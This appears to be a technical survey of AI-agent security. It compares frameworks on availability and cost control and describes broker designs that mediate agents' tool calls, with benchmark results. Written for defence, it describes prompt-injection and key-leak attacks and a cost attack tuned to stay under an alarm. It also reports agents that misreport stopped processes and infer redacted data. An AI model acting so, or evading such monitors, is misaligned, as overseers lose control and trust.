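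Costs can also rise without any obvious malfunction. Schmalbach found that his coding sessions used 2.25 times as many tokens after he moved from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models had the same listed prices for input and output. These are one developer's records, and his work may have changed as well. Still, a company that sets a budget for its agent should remeasure the cost per task whenever it changes the model.

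*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, an analysis by the data-security company Cyera, identified 344 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which agents had harmed an organisation, drawn from more than 7,200 public reports. No outside attacker was involved in 188 of them, which gives some idea of how common accidents are among reported cases. The outcomes across all 344 cases included runaway spending on paid services and unauthorised financial operations. The count covers only incidents that became public, and many of them involved deleted data or outages instead of unexpected bills.

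### Computation, cloud resources and purchases

An agent can spend money on computation, cloud resources and purchases. Ending the session stops the spending on computation, but not necessarily the other two.

Computation costs include the model's tokens and fees for services such as paid search. The accounts-payable company is billed separately for each, so a limit at the model provider would not cover the search firm's charges. Thieves can also spend the company's money on computation without going through the agent. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that criminals hijack companies' access to AI models and resell it, and that victims have received bills of over $100,000 for one day and up to $1 million in total. Unlike someone who pads search results, these thieves have an obvious financial motive. A limit inside the host runtime would not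 stop them, because their requests never pass through it.

Cloud resources are services, such as servers and storage, that the agent sets up and the company pays for by the hour or month. If an agent rents a server at $2 an hour to run a test and never shuts it down, the company pays $1,440 over the next 30 days, even if the agent makes no further calls. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) found that agents readily start background processes with no condition for ending them, even for harmless requests that should take only a short time. To control these costs, the company needs a record of the resources and processes each agent has started and a way to shut them down after the session ends.

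A purchase can be expensive even if the agent makes only one call. If the clerk asks for four boxes of printer paper and the agent orders 400, the mistake uses hardly any more tokens than the correct order, so a limit on tokens or calls would not catch it. The system has to check the price and quantity before the order goes out. If the agent can place several orders, the system also has to check their total. Otherwise the agent could keep to a €500 limit on each order and still spend €5,000 in ten orders.

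## Why do security frameworks often leave out availability and cost?

A security team that wanted to prevent the $50,000 loop in Mandiant's report would probably start from a published framework, such as a list of risks or a catalogue of controls. Most well-known frameworks include something about availability, but they include less about cost, usually under a heading for another topic.

### Eight frameworks compared

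OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of ten security risks. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its list for applications built on language models. OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents in December 2025, after more than a year of work by over 100 contributors.

The US standards agency NIST has a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. It also has a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and bases its control overlays for AI agents on that catalogue. The *Agent Control Standard*, now an OWASP project, specifies the messages through which a separate program can permit, refuse or change what an agent does. Open Security Architecture publishes reusable security designs, including one for agents. The other two frameworks in the table are the five principles in *Agent Security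 is a Systems Problem* and the aims in the survey by Kim and colleagues.

"Own entry" means the framework has a heading for the property or for harm to it. "Mention" means the property comes up under another heading.

| Framework | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Cost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP list for language models, 2026 | Own entry | Own entries | Shares an entry with cost | Shares an entry with availability |
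| OWASP list for agents, 2025 | Mention | Own entries | Mention, under cascading failures | Mention, under tool misuse |
| *Agent Control Standard*, draft of version 0.1.0 | Mention | Own entries | Mention | Nothing |
| *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | Own entry | Own entry | Nothing | Nothing |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Mention, under availability |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Own entries | Own entries | Own entries | Mention, as limits on computing resources |
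| Kim and colleagues | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Mention, under availability |
| Open Security Architecture | Own entry | Own entries | Mention, under cost | Own entry |

OWASP sorts its list of agentic risks mainly by how things go wrong, so even data theft has no heading of its own. The examples in *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by the list's co-lead, emphasize confidentiality more than availability or cost. Of the ten examples, one for each risk, four involve an actual or possible leak of private data, one ends in an outage, and none ends in a runaway bill.

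In the outage example, an agent that watches for intrusions mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down systems and cutting off networks. The entry covers faults that spread between agents, so its guidance would not help if the company's only accounts-payable agent sat idle all day because the model provider was down. On cost, the full list counts excessive calls to expensive services as a form of tool misuse. Sotiropoulos also recommends throttles and rate limits to contain the damage from a misbehaving agent.

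*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* aims to prevent prohibited actions and information flows, and does not count an action as a violation if it is blocked before it runs. A monitor that refused every request would therefore meet this aim.

The mandatory core of the *Agent Control Standard* includes a message for checking that a component still responds. Optional profiles cover event records, inventories of components, the origin of data, signatures and stronger audit logs, but not uptime or spending. This fits the purpose stated on OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page, which is to have agents that people can inspect, trace and control at run time. A company could use the standard to refuse a call that would exceed a budget, but a product could conform to the standard without having a budget.

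NIST's general catalogue has controls for resisting denial of service and for allocating scarce resources. These protect resources such as memory and processor time, but a customer who has enough of both can still receive a very large bill. Open Security Architecture comes closest to covering cost fully. Its design includes a block for "cost and resource governance", with token budgets, limits on calls per session, a maximum running time and circuit breakers triggered by cost. The NIST controls listed with that block cover event logging, continuous monitoring, least privilege and risk strategy. None of them limits spending, so a designer who follows the references still has to work out how to do that.

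Only one of the eight frameworks ignores availability altogether, and two ignore cost, so the usual complaint is too broad. But most of them lack a testable requirement, such as "no task can spend more than its approved amount".

### How "unbounded consumption" rose to sixth place

OWASP's list for language models is the best evidence that attention to cost is growing. The first edition, in 2023, ranked "model denial of service" fourth. OWASP broadened the entry to "unbounded consumption" for the 2025 edition and placed it tenth, then raised it to sixth in 2026.

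Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) summarises the current definition as an application allowing excessive and uncontrolled use of its model, which lets attackers disrupt the service, run up unsustainable costs, or clone the model by collecting its outputs. Cloning is a theft of intellectual property, so the entry covers confidentiality as well as availability and cost.

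Combining them has a drawback, because a limit that protects one property may not protect another. Suppose the company allows each clerk 20 requests an hour. That may keep the agent available to everyone. But one request can set off 100 calls to the model, which cost $15.45 in the earlier worked example, so a single clerk could still spend $309 an hour. According to Invicti, a security company, OWASP no longer considers it sufficient to limit requests. The 2026 entry calls for cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers on agents.

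Invicti attributes the rise in rank to this change of emphasis, from denial of service to attacks that cost the attacker almost nothing and the victim a great deal. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP's stated reason was the resources and costs involved. ReversingLabs quotes Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, who says an agent caught in an accidental loop can drain a budget just as an attacker can. Invicti, ReversingLabs and Pillar Security all sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in new risks, but the measurements of Zhang and others support the technical point.

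OWASP's ranking is best read as a considered opinion about where to spend effort. A higher rank does not mean that runaway bills became more common. OWASP combines practitioners' opinions with incident records, and it gives opinion enough weight to override the records. Prompt injection came first for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low incident count to companies working hard to stop injection, so that few clean attacks reach a public database. Misinformation came seventh, even though it is among the leading risks by number of incidents.

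### What developers build

Zhang and colleagues searched public code for cost safeguards. They collected 4,535 repositories of MCP servers and related connection software, of which 3,830 had usable source code. They ran an automated search, checked every match manually, and confirmed a safeguard in 71 of those 3,830 repositories, or 1.9%.

That figure was far too low because the researchers had collected only a few files from each repository, typically one. When they read 95 randomly chosen repositories in full, they found safeguards in 17 (17.9%), 16 of which the first search had missed. They looked for limits on the size of the model's input, how fast that input grows, repeated tool calls, and total spending. One repository limited total spending, and none had all four kinds of limit.

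One case in a sample of 95 is compatible with a true share of about 0.2% to 5.7%, so spending limits are rare in this kind of software even at the upper end of that range. However, the audit covered only source code, and an operator might instead set a limit in the configuration of a running system.

A more serious difficulty is that MCP servers may be the wrong place to look for spending limits. A server that returns search results has no information about what the model provider charges or how much the clerk's task has cost so far. When Zhang and colleagues reported the risk to the maintainers of the MCP software kit for Python, the maintainers closed the report, saying that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model. Zhang and colleagues agree that the decision belongs to the host. Their audit therefore shows that a company cannot count on its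 tool suppliers to limit its spending, but not how many companies limit it themselves.

### An old omission

Security work neglected availability long before AI agents existed. In their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder divided security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification of information, and unauthorised denial of use. Their examples of denial included crashing a system and firing a bullet into a computer. But most of the paper deals with mechanisms that control who may read or change information.

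The US Department of Defense was concerned more narrowly with keeping classified documents away from people without clearance. Its 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, graded computer systems largely by how well they enforced this restriction. A manufacturer could earn the highest grade without showing that its system could resist denial of service.

Virgil Gligor argued in the same year that denial of service was a separate problem. Authorized users can keep each other from being served, as when the marketing department's 10,000 reviews kept the clerk from being served, and checking permissions doesn't prevent this. Gligor proposed judging a service by whether it responds within a maximum waiting time. A decade later, Roger Needham illustrated the problem with a bank's burglar alarm, which a robber can defeat by blocking the line to the monitoring station, without reading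 or altering anything sent over it.

Security frameworks often neglect availability partly because a monitor can refuse a forbidden request but cannot make a broken service respond. Cost had even less of a place in them. Operators of shared computers in the 1970s often charged departments for processor time and could cut off accounts that ran out of funds, but they generally considered this accounting rather than security.

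The early emphasis on disclosure is documented, but its effect on today's frameworks is an inference. Some of the early vocabulary survives in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, where two of the five principles, least privilege and complete mediation, are also on Saltzer and Schroeder's list of design principles. But NIST comes from the same tradition and gives availability a prominent place, so history can only be part of the explanation.

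### Which incidents and tests get attention

When OWASP (2025) released its agentic list, it said the contributors had designed the entries to respond to known incidents. It cited the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, destructive tool use involving Amazon's coding assistant Q, and agents that went beyond their intended scope with leaked credentials.

A list compiled this way has the same gaps as the public record. A researcher who discovers a leak can report it to the vendor, get credit and publish, while a company that receives a surprising bill can complain to its provider but has little reason to tell anyone else. That difference in incentives is an inference, but the dates do suggest a gap in the record. Mandiant published its $50,000 case in 2026, and the Codex user's $78,000 session took place that July, so the contributors to the December 2025 list could not have cited either.

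The contributors may also have assumed that other people were handling the problem. Sotiropoulos's slides group threats by the technology they arose from and put denial of service under "traditional cyber", next to ransomware and phishing. The risks listed as new with agents are tool misuse, abuse of identity, insecure protocols, memory poisoning and the difficulty of scaling human oversight. OWASP also intends teams to use the agentic list together with the one for language models, which has the entry on consumption, so the omission may be a deliberate division of labour. But a team that reads only the agentic list, as its title might lead agent builders to do, will miss that entry.

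Benchmarks have a similar bias. AgentDojo, which Costa, Debenedetti, Muruaga and many others used to test their defences, measures successful injections and completed tasks. A successful injection is easy to define because the agent either makes the attacker's payment or doesn't. To measure a cost attack, researchers first have to decide how much spending is too much and what to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues could not use two earlier cost attacks, *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, as direct comparisons because the original code was not public and the settings and measures were different.

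It is harder to show that benchmarks influence what frameworks include. Frameworks may instead influence benchmarks, with researchers building tests for whatever OWASP ranks first.

NIST's AI 100-2 neglects cost because it covers adversarial attacks by design, and runaway bills are often accidents. Some people suggest the same reason for frameworks in general, but it does not explain the others very well. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses outside attackers, but applies its requirements equally to model errors and to models with the wrong objectives. Sotiropoulos illustrates rogue agents with the deletion of Replit's production database, which involved no attacker. Frameworks for agents do count accidents, at least when an agent destroys data, but accidents that only cost money seem to get less notice.

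### Runtimes that rely on the model to stop

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ring-0 by Default* that a coding agent does much of what an operating system does, such as managing files, starting processes and loading extensions, but lacks most of the protections that operating systems acquired over five decades. The title refers to ring 0, the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs with full control of the machine.

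Li and colleagues took a checklist of 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in the documentation, source code and research on agents. They found one that works in essentially the same way for 11 mechanisms and none for 65. None of the six mechanisms for resource accounting had a counterpart. On Linux, an administrator can cap the memory or processor time that a group of programs uses, but the researchers found no comparable limit on an agent's files, processes, memory or tokens.

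One explanation for the gap is that agent developers treated the model as a cooperative component. Operating system designers treated any running program as possibly hostile and added each protection in response to a particular threat. Agent developers added the functions of an operating system within about three years, but the protections came late or only as advice to the model.

The basic agent loop fits this account because, unless the runtime has its own limit, the model's output determines when the loop ends and the spending stops. Zhang and colleagues add that the model is poorly suited to controlling this. It selects the next tool call by how useful it looks for the task, while only the host has access to the total bill and the budget. Writing "spend no more than €5" in the agent's instructions does not fix this, since the model may not follow them.

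Tokens also have no exact precedent in an operating system. A program that uses up its memory allowance causes problems on one machine, and those problems end when the program stops. An agent that uses up its tokens has also spent money, which can't be recovered by stopping the agent. Developers therefore cannot simply copy existing resource limits, though those limits are a reasonable model.

The count of 65 is uncertain because Li and colleagues relied on their own analysis of documentation and design for 84 of the 116 mechanisms. They tested 25 mechanisms on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and changed two verdicts from "missing" to "present but weakly enforced". Other verdicts might also change with testing, and the products change often. In the experiments, they also found that an agent could report that it had stopped a background task while the underlying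 process kept running, because the task's identifier referred only to a wrapper around the process. A user who believed the report might keep paying for that process.

A checklist of this kind can reveal a missing protection before anyone has exploited it, which a list of known attacks cannot do. For example, none of the agent-security taxonomies that Li and colleagues examined had a category for time, but operating systems have a trusted clock, so the researchers checked whether agents do. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. A checklist could have revealed the omission of cost in the same way, because textbooks have covered resource limits for decades.

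Trust in the model cannot fully explain the omission either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as untrusted throughout, even as a potential attacker of the system that confines it, but has no principle for availability or cost.

### Should operations teams look after the bill?

In many companies, finance sets the computing budget and an operations team monitors the spending. This may be why security frameworks contain little about spending, though that explanation doesn't appear in any of the eight frameworks. There are good reasons to divide the work this way.

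Operations staff already have the quotas, dashboards and alerts. They know that the accounts-payable agent is busiest at the end of the month, so they are less likely than a security team to set a cap that stops invoices on the last working day. The harm is also milder than in other incidents. Most of the attack sessions that Zhang and colleagues priced cost less than a few dollars, and a company can absorb an excess charge, but it can't undo the leak of Birch's contract price to Alder. A list limited to ten risks has to leave something out, and it makes sense to omit one that another department already manages.

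The argument is weaker where an agent can spend quickly. In Mandiant's case, the reports and email warnings that suit a monthly budget would have recorded the loss but not prevented it.

Operations teams also tend to set their alerts for faults, but an attacker, unlike a fault, can adapt to an alert. To test their own defences, Zhang and colleagues constructed a sequence in which the model's input grew by 9,999 tokens per step, just under the 10,000 that would have triggered the growth alarm. A different limit caught the sequence, but a team that had planned only for accidents might have set a single threshold.

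An unusual bill may also be the first sign of a break-in. When thieves resell a company's access to a model, as in the cases Markovic describes, the finance department may notice before the security team does. If finance treats the charge as ordinary overspending and raises the budget, the thieves can carry on. Similarly, an attacker may exhaust a quota to force a switch to a weaker fallback model. In both cases the spending matters more as evidence of an attack than as a loss, but the people who see it have not been asked to look for attacks.

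None of this requires the security team to take over the budget. Finance can decide how much the accounts-payable agent may spend, and operations can run the service and adjust the limit at month-end. Someone still has to test that a supplier's email cannot get around the limit and that the agent cannot raise the limit itself, which neither finance nor operations would normally do. An entry in a security framework would assign that work.

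A small company could reasonably do without a framework that covers availability and cost. If its agent processes invoices on €200 of prepaid credit, with automatic top-ups switched off and no other way to spend money, an attacker can waste €200 at most. The invoices would then wait until someone added more credit.

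## How can one broker or gateway enforce several properties at once?

A company whose agent can pay from its bank account and run up an open-ended bill with a model provider needs protection beyond €200 of prepaid credit. A single broker can intercept the agent's requests, work out who is making them and decide whether to let them through. Separate products for tracking private data, authorising payments, sharing out capacity and capping spending would each have to repeat this work. The idea of a shared broker comes from James Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force.

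### The reference monitor

The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, and it worried that one of them could write a program to read the others' files. Anderson proposed that a single mechanism check every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a record of what its user may do. He called this concept the reference monitor and required any version of it to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and small enough to verify.

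To protect the check from tampering, an agent system must keep it out of the model's instructions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that an injection could otherwise defeat both the check and the action it was guarding. The agent also must not be able to edit the rules, which is a practical concern for a coding agent that can change files on its own machine. It must not be able to choose whose rules apply, either. If the accounts-payable agent could write "acting for the finance director" into a tool call, it would gain the director's limits. The monitor therefore has to establish identity from the connection and ignore any identity stated in the call.

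Complete mediation means that the agent can reach anything the monitor controls only through the monitor. Removing the payment tool from the list that the runtime shows the model is not enough. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, note that a hidden tool still needs a check if it would run when called. A payment gateway also fails to provide complete mediation if the agent can find the bank key in a settings file and contact the bank through its shell.

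Small size is the hardest requirement to meet. A payment monitor must identify which field of the bank's message holds the account number, and a mail monitor needs a different translator. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AgentKernel's trusted computing base is not small. It includes a remote registry, a local security kernel, three adapters and part of the operating system. Each property a company adds to a broker adds code. Keeping language models out of the decision helps because the same request under the same rules then gets the same answer, and people can test it.

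Anderson's monitor was also meant for permissions, which are not used up. A clerk who may read a file can read it any number of times. Each use reduces a budget, so a monitor that enforces one has to keep a running total across every session that spends from it.

### Where the check can sit

There are five main places between the model and the outside world for a check.

| Place | What passes through it | What it misses | What it can protect |
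|---|---|---|---|
| Model gateway, between the runtime and the model provider | Every model input and output, with token counts | Whether a tool call ran and what it cost | Token budget; availability, through quotas and fallback models; data the provider should not receive |
| Tool gateway, between the runtime and the tool servers | Tool names, arguments and results | Token use; tools that the runtime or the model provider runs itself | Confidentiality and integrity; cost of purchases and paid calls; fair shares of each tool |
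| Credential broker | Every request that needs a credential it holds | Actions that need no credential, such as deleting a local file | Secrecy of keys; integrity, cost and fair use of the services behind those keys |
| Network exit | Destination and size of each outgoing connection | The content of encrypted traffic; local actions; requests from the provider's servers | Confidentiality; access to paid services |
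| Host runtime | The task, the session history and every tool call it dispatches | What a program does after a tool starts it; use of stolen keys elsewhere | All four, if the agent cannot tamper with it |

A model gateway is the obvious place to enforce a token budget, but it would not detect the mistaken order for 400 boxes of paper. A tool gateway can check the quantity and refuse the order, but it has no record of the tokens the agent used. If a network exit handles only encrypted traffic, it can block an unknown destination but cannot distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one when both go to the bank.

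The credential broker has an advantage over the other enforcement points because an agent gains little by bypassing it. An agent that has the bank key can bypass a tool gateway and still pay, but if only the broker has the key, the bank refuses any order from anywhere else.

The host runtime has the most information but is the easiest to tamper with. Zou and colleagues note that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit runs its policy engine in the same process as the agents, so the two share one trust boundary. *Agentao* also puts its checks in the runtime. It lists eight threats, including irreversible actions and failures that nobody can trace afterwards, but does not include outages or runaway bills.

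The accounts-payable company could combine these places in one broker that holds the keys for the model provider, the bank and the search firm. A network rule would let the agent's machine connect only to that broker. Model inputs and tool results would then pass through the broker, which could add up all the costs and keep the data labels itself, without trusting the runtime for them. The runtime would still have to control local actions, such as deleting files.

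### One payment through the broker

Suppose the agent asks to pay Alder's invoice 118, for €4,200, and a manager has already approved the payment. The broker handles the request as follows.

```
handle(call, connection):
    who = identify(connection)                             # 1
    if not policy_allows(who, call):  refuse               # 2
    if not labels_allow(who, call):   refuse               # 3
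    hold = reserve(who.budget, maximum_cost(call))         # 4
    if no hold:                       refuse
    if not rate_allows(who, call):    release hold, refuse # 5
    request = attach_credential(call)                      # 6
    result  = execute(request)                             # 7
    reply   = filter(result, who)                          # 8
    settle(hold, actual_cost(result))                      # 9
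    log(who, call, result)                                 # 10
    return reply
```

| Step | What happens with invoice 118 | Property |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify | The connection belongs to the payment sub-agent, working for the clerk on last night's invoices | All four |
| 2. Check policy | The account matches Alder's contract, the amount is within the purchase order, and the manager's approval covers this payment | Integrity |
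| 3. Check labels | The reference line contains only the invoice number, which Alder may read | Confidentiality |
| 4. Reserve budget | The broker sets aside €4,200 and the bank's 20-cent fee, so another payment cannot use the same money | Cost control |
| 5. Apply rate limit | The finance department is below its share of the bank's request limit | Availability |
| 6. Attach credential | The broker adds the bank key, which the agent never receives | Confidentiality and integrity |
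| 7. Execute | The broker sends the order with a unique number and a time limit | Integrity and availability |
| 8. Filter result | The broker removes the company's account balance from the bank's reply | Confidentiality |
| 9. Record cost | The broker replaces the reserved amount with the actual charge | Cost control |
| 10. Write log | The broker records who asked, what it decided, what the bank did and what it cost | Evidence for all four |

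The broker attaches the key only after every check has passed, so a refused request never receives it. If the bank does not answer in time, the broker should keep the €4,200 reserved until it finds out whether the payment went through. It should also write a log entry before step 7, because a crash just after the payment would otherwise leave the payment unrecorded. It should log refusals too, since a run of them may be the first sign of an attack.

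### What the properties can share

The identity from the first step determines which policy, labels, budget and rate limit apply. With four separate products, the spending monitor might identify the agent by its API key, the label tracker by a session number and the bank by the company's account, so someone investigating an unusual bill would have to match the records by hand. A single identity lets them search the log once to find which email the agent had read before it started spending. Revoking that identity also stops the agent's payments, searches and model calls together.

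AgentKernel goes furthest in enforcing several properties through one component, a local security kernel. For each agent, the kernel holds a private key and a signed identity card that ties the agent to its developer, code, operator and the place where it runs. This identity affects how far the system trusts the agent's messages, which stored memories the agent may retrieve, and which files and network addresses its tools may reach. A guard in the operating system applies the file and network limits to every program a tool starts, so a malicious tool can't escape them by launching another program. If the operator revokes a parent agent's card, the cards of its sub-agents also become invalid.

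AgentKernel lets an agent do only what its developer, its operator and the current context all permit. Muruaga's rule for sub-agents also combines permissions by intersection. Zou and colleagues support AgentKernel's design with a security analysis but list no experiments among their contributions.

A shared decision point also allows rules that combine several properties. Microsoft gives the example of a Slack credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous after the agent has read a confidential document. A check based only on the credential and the channel would produce the same result in both cases. The accounts-payable company might allow the agent €20 of searches per task, but only €2 once it has read an email from an unknown sender. To enforce that rule, the decision point needs both a trust label and a running total of spending.

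The shared log has a drawback, because it collects details of suppliers, payments and staff in one place. Millstone and colleagues recommend keeping these records minimal and short-lived, separating them by customer, and not using them for decisions about employees.

### Keeping secrets on the broker's side

Jin, Guo and Cheung built a broker that lets an agent use a key without reading it (*CapSeal*, 2026). The agent first opens a session, and the broker uses the operating system to identify the process at the other end. The agent then requests a capability, which is permission for a narrow kind of action, such as sending data in a fixed format to one address on one server. If the policy allows the request, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls.

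When the agent uses the handle, CapSeal checks the session, the expiry time, the number of calls remaining and whether the request is a copy of an earlier one. It then checks the request's destination and contents before adding the key. For SSH, a protocol for logging in to another machine and running commands on it, CapSeal runs the command itself and confirms the server's identity.

Jin and colleagues prompted agents to reveal their keys. The web API key leaked in every trial with two baseline systems that gave the agent direct access to it, and in none with CapSeal. No system leaked an SSH key, and attempts to use a key on a forbidden server or for a forbidden command failed with CapSeal and with both baselines, so these tests do not show an advantage for CapSeal. The evidence is therefore much stronger for CapSeal's protection of web keys than for its control over how agents use keys.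 All harmless requests succeeded, and the broker added a median of about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command.

A company can hide a key completely because the agent never needs to reason about it, but the agent does need some of the information in an invoice. In *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026), a gateway stores the document and gives the agent a reference number with a short summary, such as the supplier, the amount and the due date. Fixed rules produce the summary without a language model. They keep at most eight fields or items per container, shorten long text and replace email addresses, account numbers and links with temporary tokens. The agent can pass the reference to another tool, but only a trusted component can use it to retrieve the document.

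FIDES also stores documents outside the main model's input, but its main model can open them and take on a stricter label. SecureClaw's agent can't open them and has to work with the summary, so the company has to decide in advance which fields are safe to release to the agent.

### Approving one exact request

SecureClaw uses a two-stage procedure for actions such as payments and emails. In the preview stage, the agent proposes the action, and the gateway adds the caller, the session and other context that the agent cannot set. It writes the complete request $\rho$ in a standard form and computes a short code,

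$$h = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, \mathrm{Canon}(\rho)),$$

where $k$ is a secret key that the agent does not have and HMAC is a standard function for detecting changes to a message. The policy engine approves or refuses that exact code. In the commit stage, a separate executor computes the code again from the request it is about to send. If anyone has changed the recipient after approval, the codes differ and the executor refuses. It also refuses an approval that is too old or already used.

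Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with an unprotected agent and three other defences, all with GPT-4o mini. IPIGuard and DRIFT work inside the agent's runtime, while Faramesh checks actions at a boundary outside it. The benchmarks were AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentLeak, which also checks for secrets in shared memory and in messages between agents.

| System | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentLeak scenarios with a leak | ASB attacks that succeeded | ASB tasks completed under attack |
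|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 31.48% | 93.95% | 91.65% | 0.85% |
| IPIGuard | 15.26% | 78.63% | 99.60% | 22.05% |
| DRIFT | 2.38% | 72.18% | 87.75% | 0.45% |
| Faramesh | 22.89% | 93.95% | 0% | 3.70% |
| SecureClaw | 0.64% | 3.23% | 0% | 88.90% |

Faramesh stopped every ASB attack but leaked as often as the unprotected agent on AgentLeak, because it controls actions and leaves secrets in the agent's input. Ma and Schmid found the same split between controlling actions and protecting secrets when they removed parts of SecureClaw. In 24 attacked scenarios, secrets appeared in messages between agents 20.8% of the time when they removed the reference numbers, and never when they removed only the action check. The sample is small, but the result supports their argument that a company needs both protections.

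In another test, the attacker controlled the whole runtime, not just the text the model reads. The executor refused all 25 forged, altered or repeated requests and accepted four legitimate ones.

All four successful attacks on AgentDojo used actions that the policy allowed, such as an approved type of action with the wrong recipient. Muruaga's checks had a similar gap. Of the 16 leaks on AgentLeak, 15 were in the agent's final answer. When there was no attack, SecureClaw also lowered the completion rate on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 60.8%. GPT-4o mini is an old model, but in further runs with five model versions, no ASB attack succeeded and agents completed between 83.6% and 94.2% of tasks.

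SecureClaw's completion rate under attack is high partly because its refusals offer a safe alternative. When the executor refuses an action, it returns a fixed message suggesting one, such as saving a draft and asking for approval. On 50 ASB tasks, these messages raised completion from 70% to 86% without letting any attack through. The policy check took about 15 milliseconds in the simpler configuration, much less than a model takes to respond.

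### Trimming requests and results

Refusing a whole request sometimes withholds more than necessary. If the accounts-payable agent asks for Alder's record and that record also contains the owner's home address, the company would prefer to return the record without the address. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda built a boundary that can edit a request before it reaches a tool and the result before it reaches the model. It can restrict a search to certain records, cap the number returned, delete fields and mask passwords within text. It can also hold a call until a decision comes from outside the agent.

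The owner of the data sets the maximum that any agent may do, and a second policy can only restrict that further for a particular agent. The researchers proved that the order of the rules doesn't change the outcome and that adding a restriction to an agent's policy never gives it more access. The proof assumes that every call passes through the boundary and that someone has correctly described each tool's data.

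That description is often missing. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 100 popular open-source MCP servers, in which only 234 of 1,856 tools declared the format of their results. For the other tools, the company would have to write a description and update it whenever the tool changed, because software cannot reliably delete a field it cannot identify.

The researchers tested 71 tasks in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work, with four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They compared agents with no data-handling rules, agents with six rules in the prompt, and agents with both those rules and the boundary.

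| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted task fulfilled safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

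The prompt made the agents' answers more discreet but did little to keep protected data away from the model. A separate model that reviewed the agent's messages before they went out had a similar weakness, because it acted only after the data had reached the agent's model or the change had happened. With one of the four models, agents with this reviewer still failed in 58.6% of trials, while agents with the boundary failed in none. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls.

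If each group of related tasks counts equally, the boundary reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, a smaller but still large effect. The drop in fulfilled tasks is partly deliberate, since the rules were supposed to deny ten of the 71 tasks and hold two others. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the test provides little evidence of how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work. Two language models judged whether agents had fulfilled the tasks, and they agreed 87.2% of the time.

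Some information still leaked. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent searched on a hidden email field and learned from the number of matches which names it contained. The boundary had removed the field from the results but still let the agent search by it. Explicit secrecy in FIDES does not cover indirect flows like these.

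### What the built systems leave out

CapSeal, SecureClaw, the Redpanda boundary and AgentKernel all concentrate on confidentiality and integrity.

| System | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Cost control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CapSeal | Keys | Permitted servers, request formats and commands | Limits on calls and output size | Limits on calls, not on money |
| SecureClaw | Protected documents and fields | Exact approved requests | Safe alternatives after a refusal | Not among its stated goals |
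| Boundary by Millstone and colleagues | Records, fields and text | Permitted operations and changes | Cap on records returned | Cumulative limits, designed but not run in the released version |
| AgentKernel | Keys and labelled memory | Permissions from tool call to operating system | Separation of tasks that run at the same time | Not among its stated guarantees |

None of the main experiments on these systems simulated an outage or an attack meant to run up costs. CapSeal's call quota comes closest to a spending control, but a quota of ten calls could allow ten searches regardless of how much each one costs. Millstone and colleagues report that Redpanda's production system enforces rules on accumulated activity, but their results cover only the simplified version they released.

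Much of this gap comes from the need to keep running totals. SecureClaw can approve a payment by examining one request and its context. To enforce a daily limit, it would also need a reliable record of every other payment that day, including those still in progress. Because all requests pass through a broker, it can also switch to a fallback model when a service fails, pause calls and reserve capacity for urgent work, though it cannot repair the service itself. Existing designs could therefore add cost control and availability, but the experiments do not yet show how well the two would work together.

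### Standard places for a check

A company with agents from several suppliers would have to connect its broker to each of them separately unless the suppliers agreed on a common method. The *Agent Control Standard*, covered in TechIntelPro's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for AI Governance* (May 2026), defines such a method using hooks. A hook is a point at which the runtime pauses, sends a separate program called the Guardian a description of what is about to happen, and waits for a verdict.

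Before the accounts-payable agent pays invoice 118, the runtime would send the Guardian the payment tool's name and arguments. The Guardian can answer allow, deny, modify, ask or defer. After the bank replies, a second hook lets the Guardian examine the result. Draft version 0.1.0 defines 16 hooks. Every conforming system must have at least the hooks for the start and end of a session, the incoming task, tool calls, their results and the agent's response. The others cover events such as reading and writing memory, shortening the session history and starting sub-agents.

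The standard also requires a session record in which each entry updates a running cryptographic fingerprint of the history, so later changes can be detected. An optional profile adds a fingerprint of each request's contents. Without this profile, the running fingerprint may cover only the fact that a payment call took place, not the account it named.

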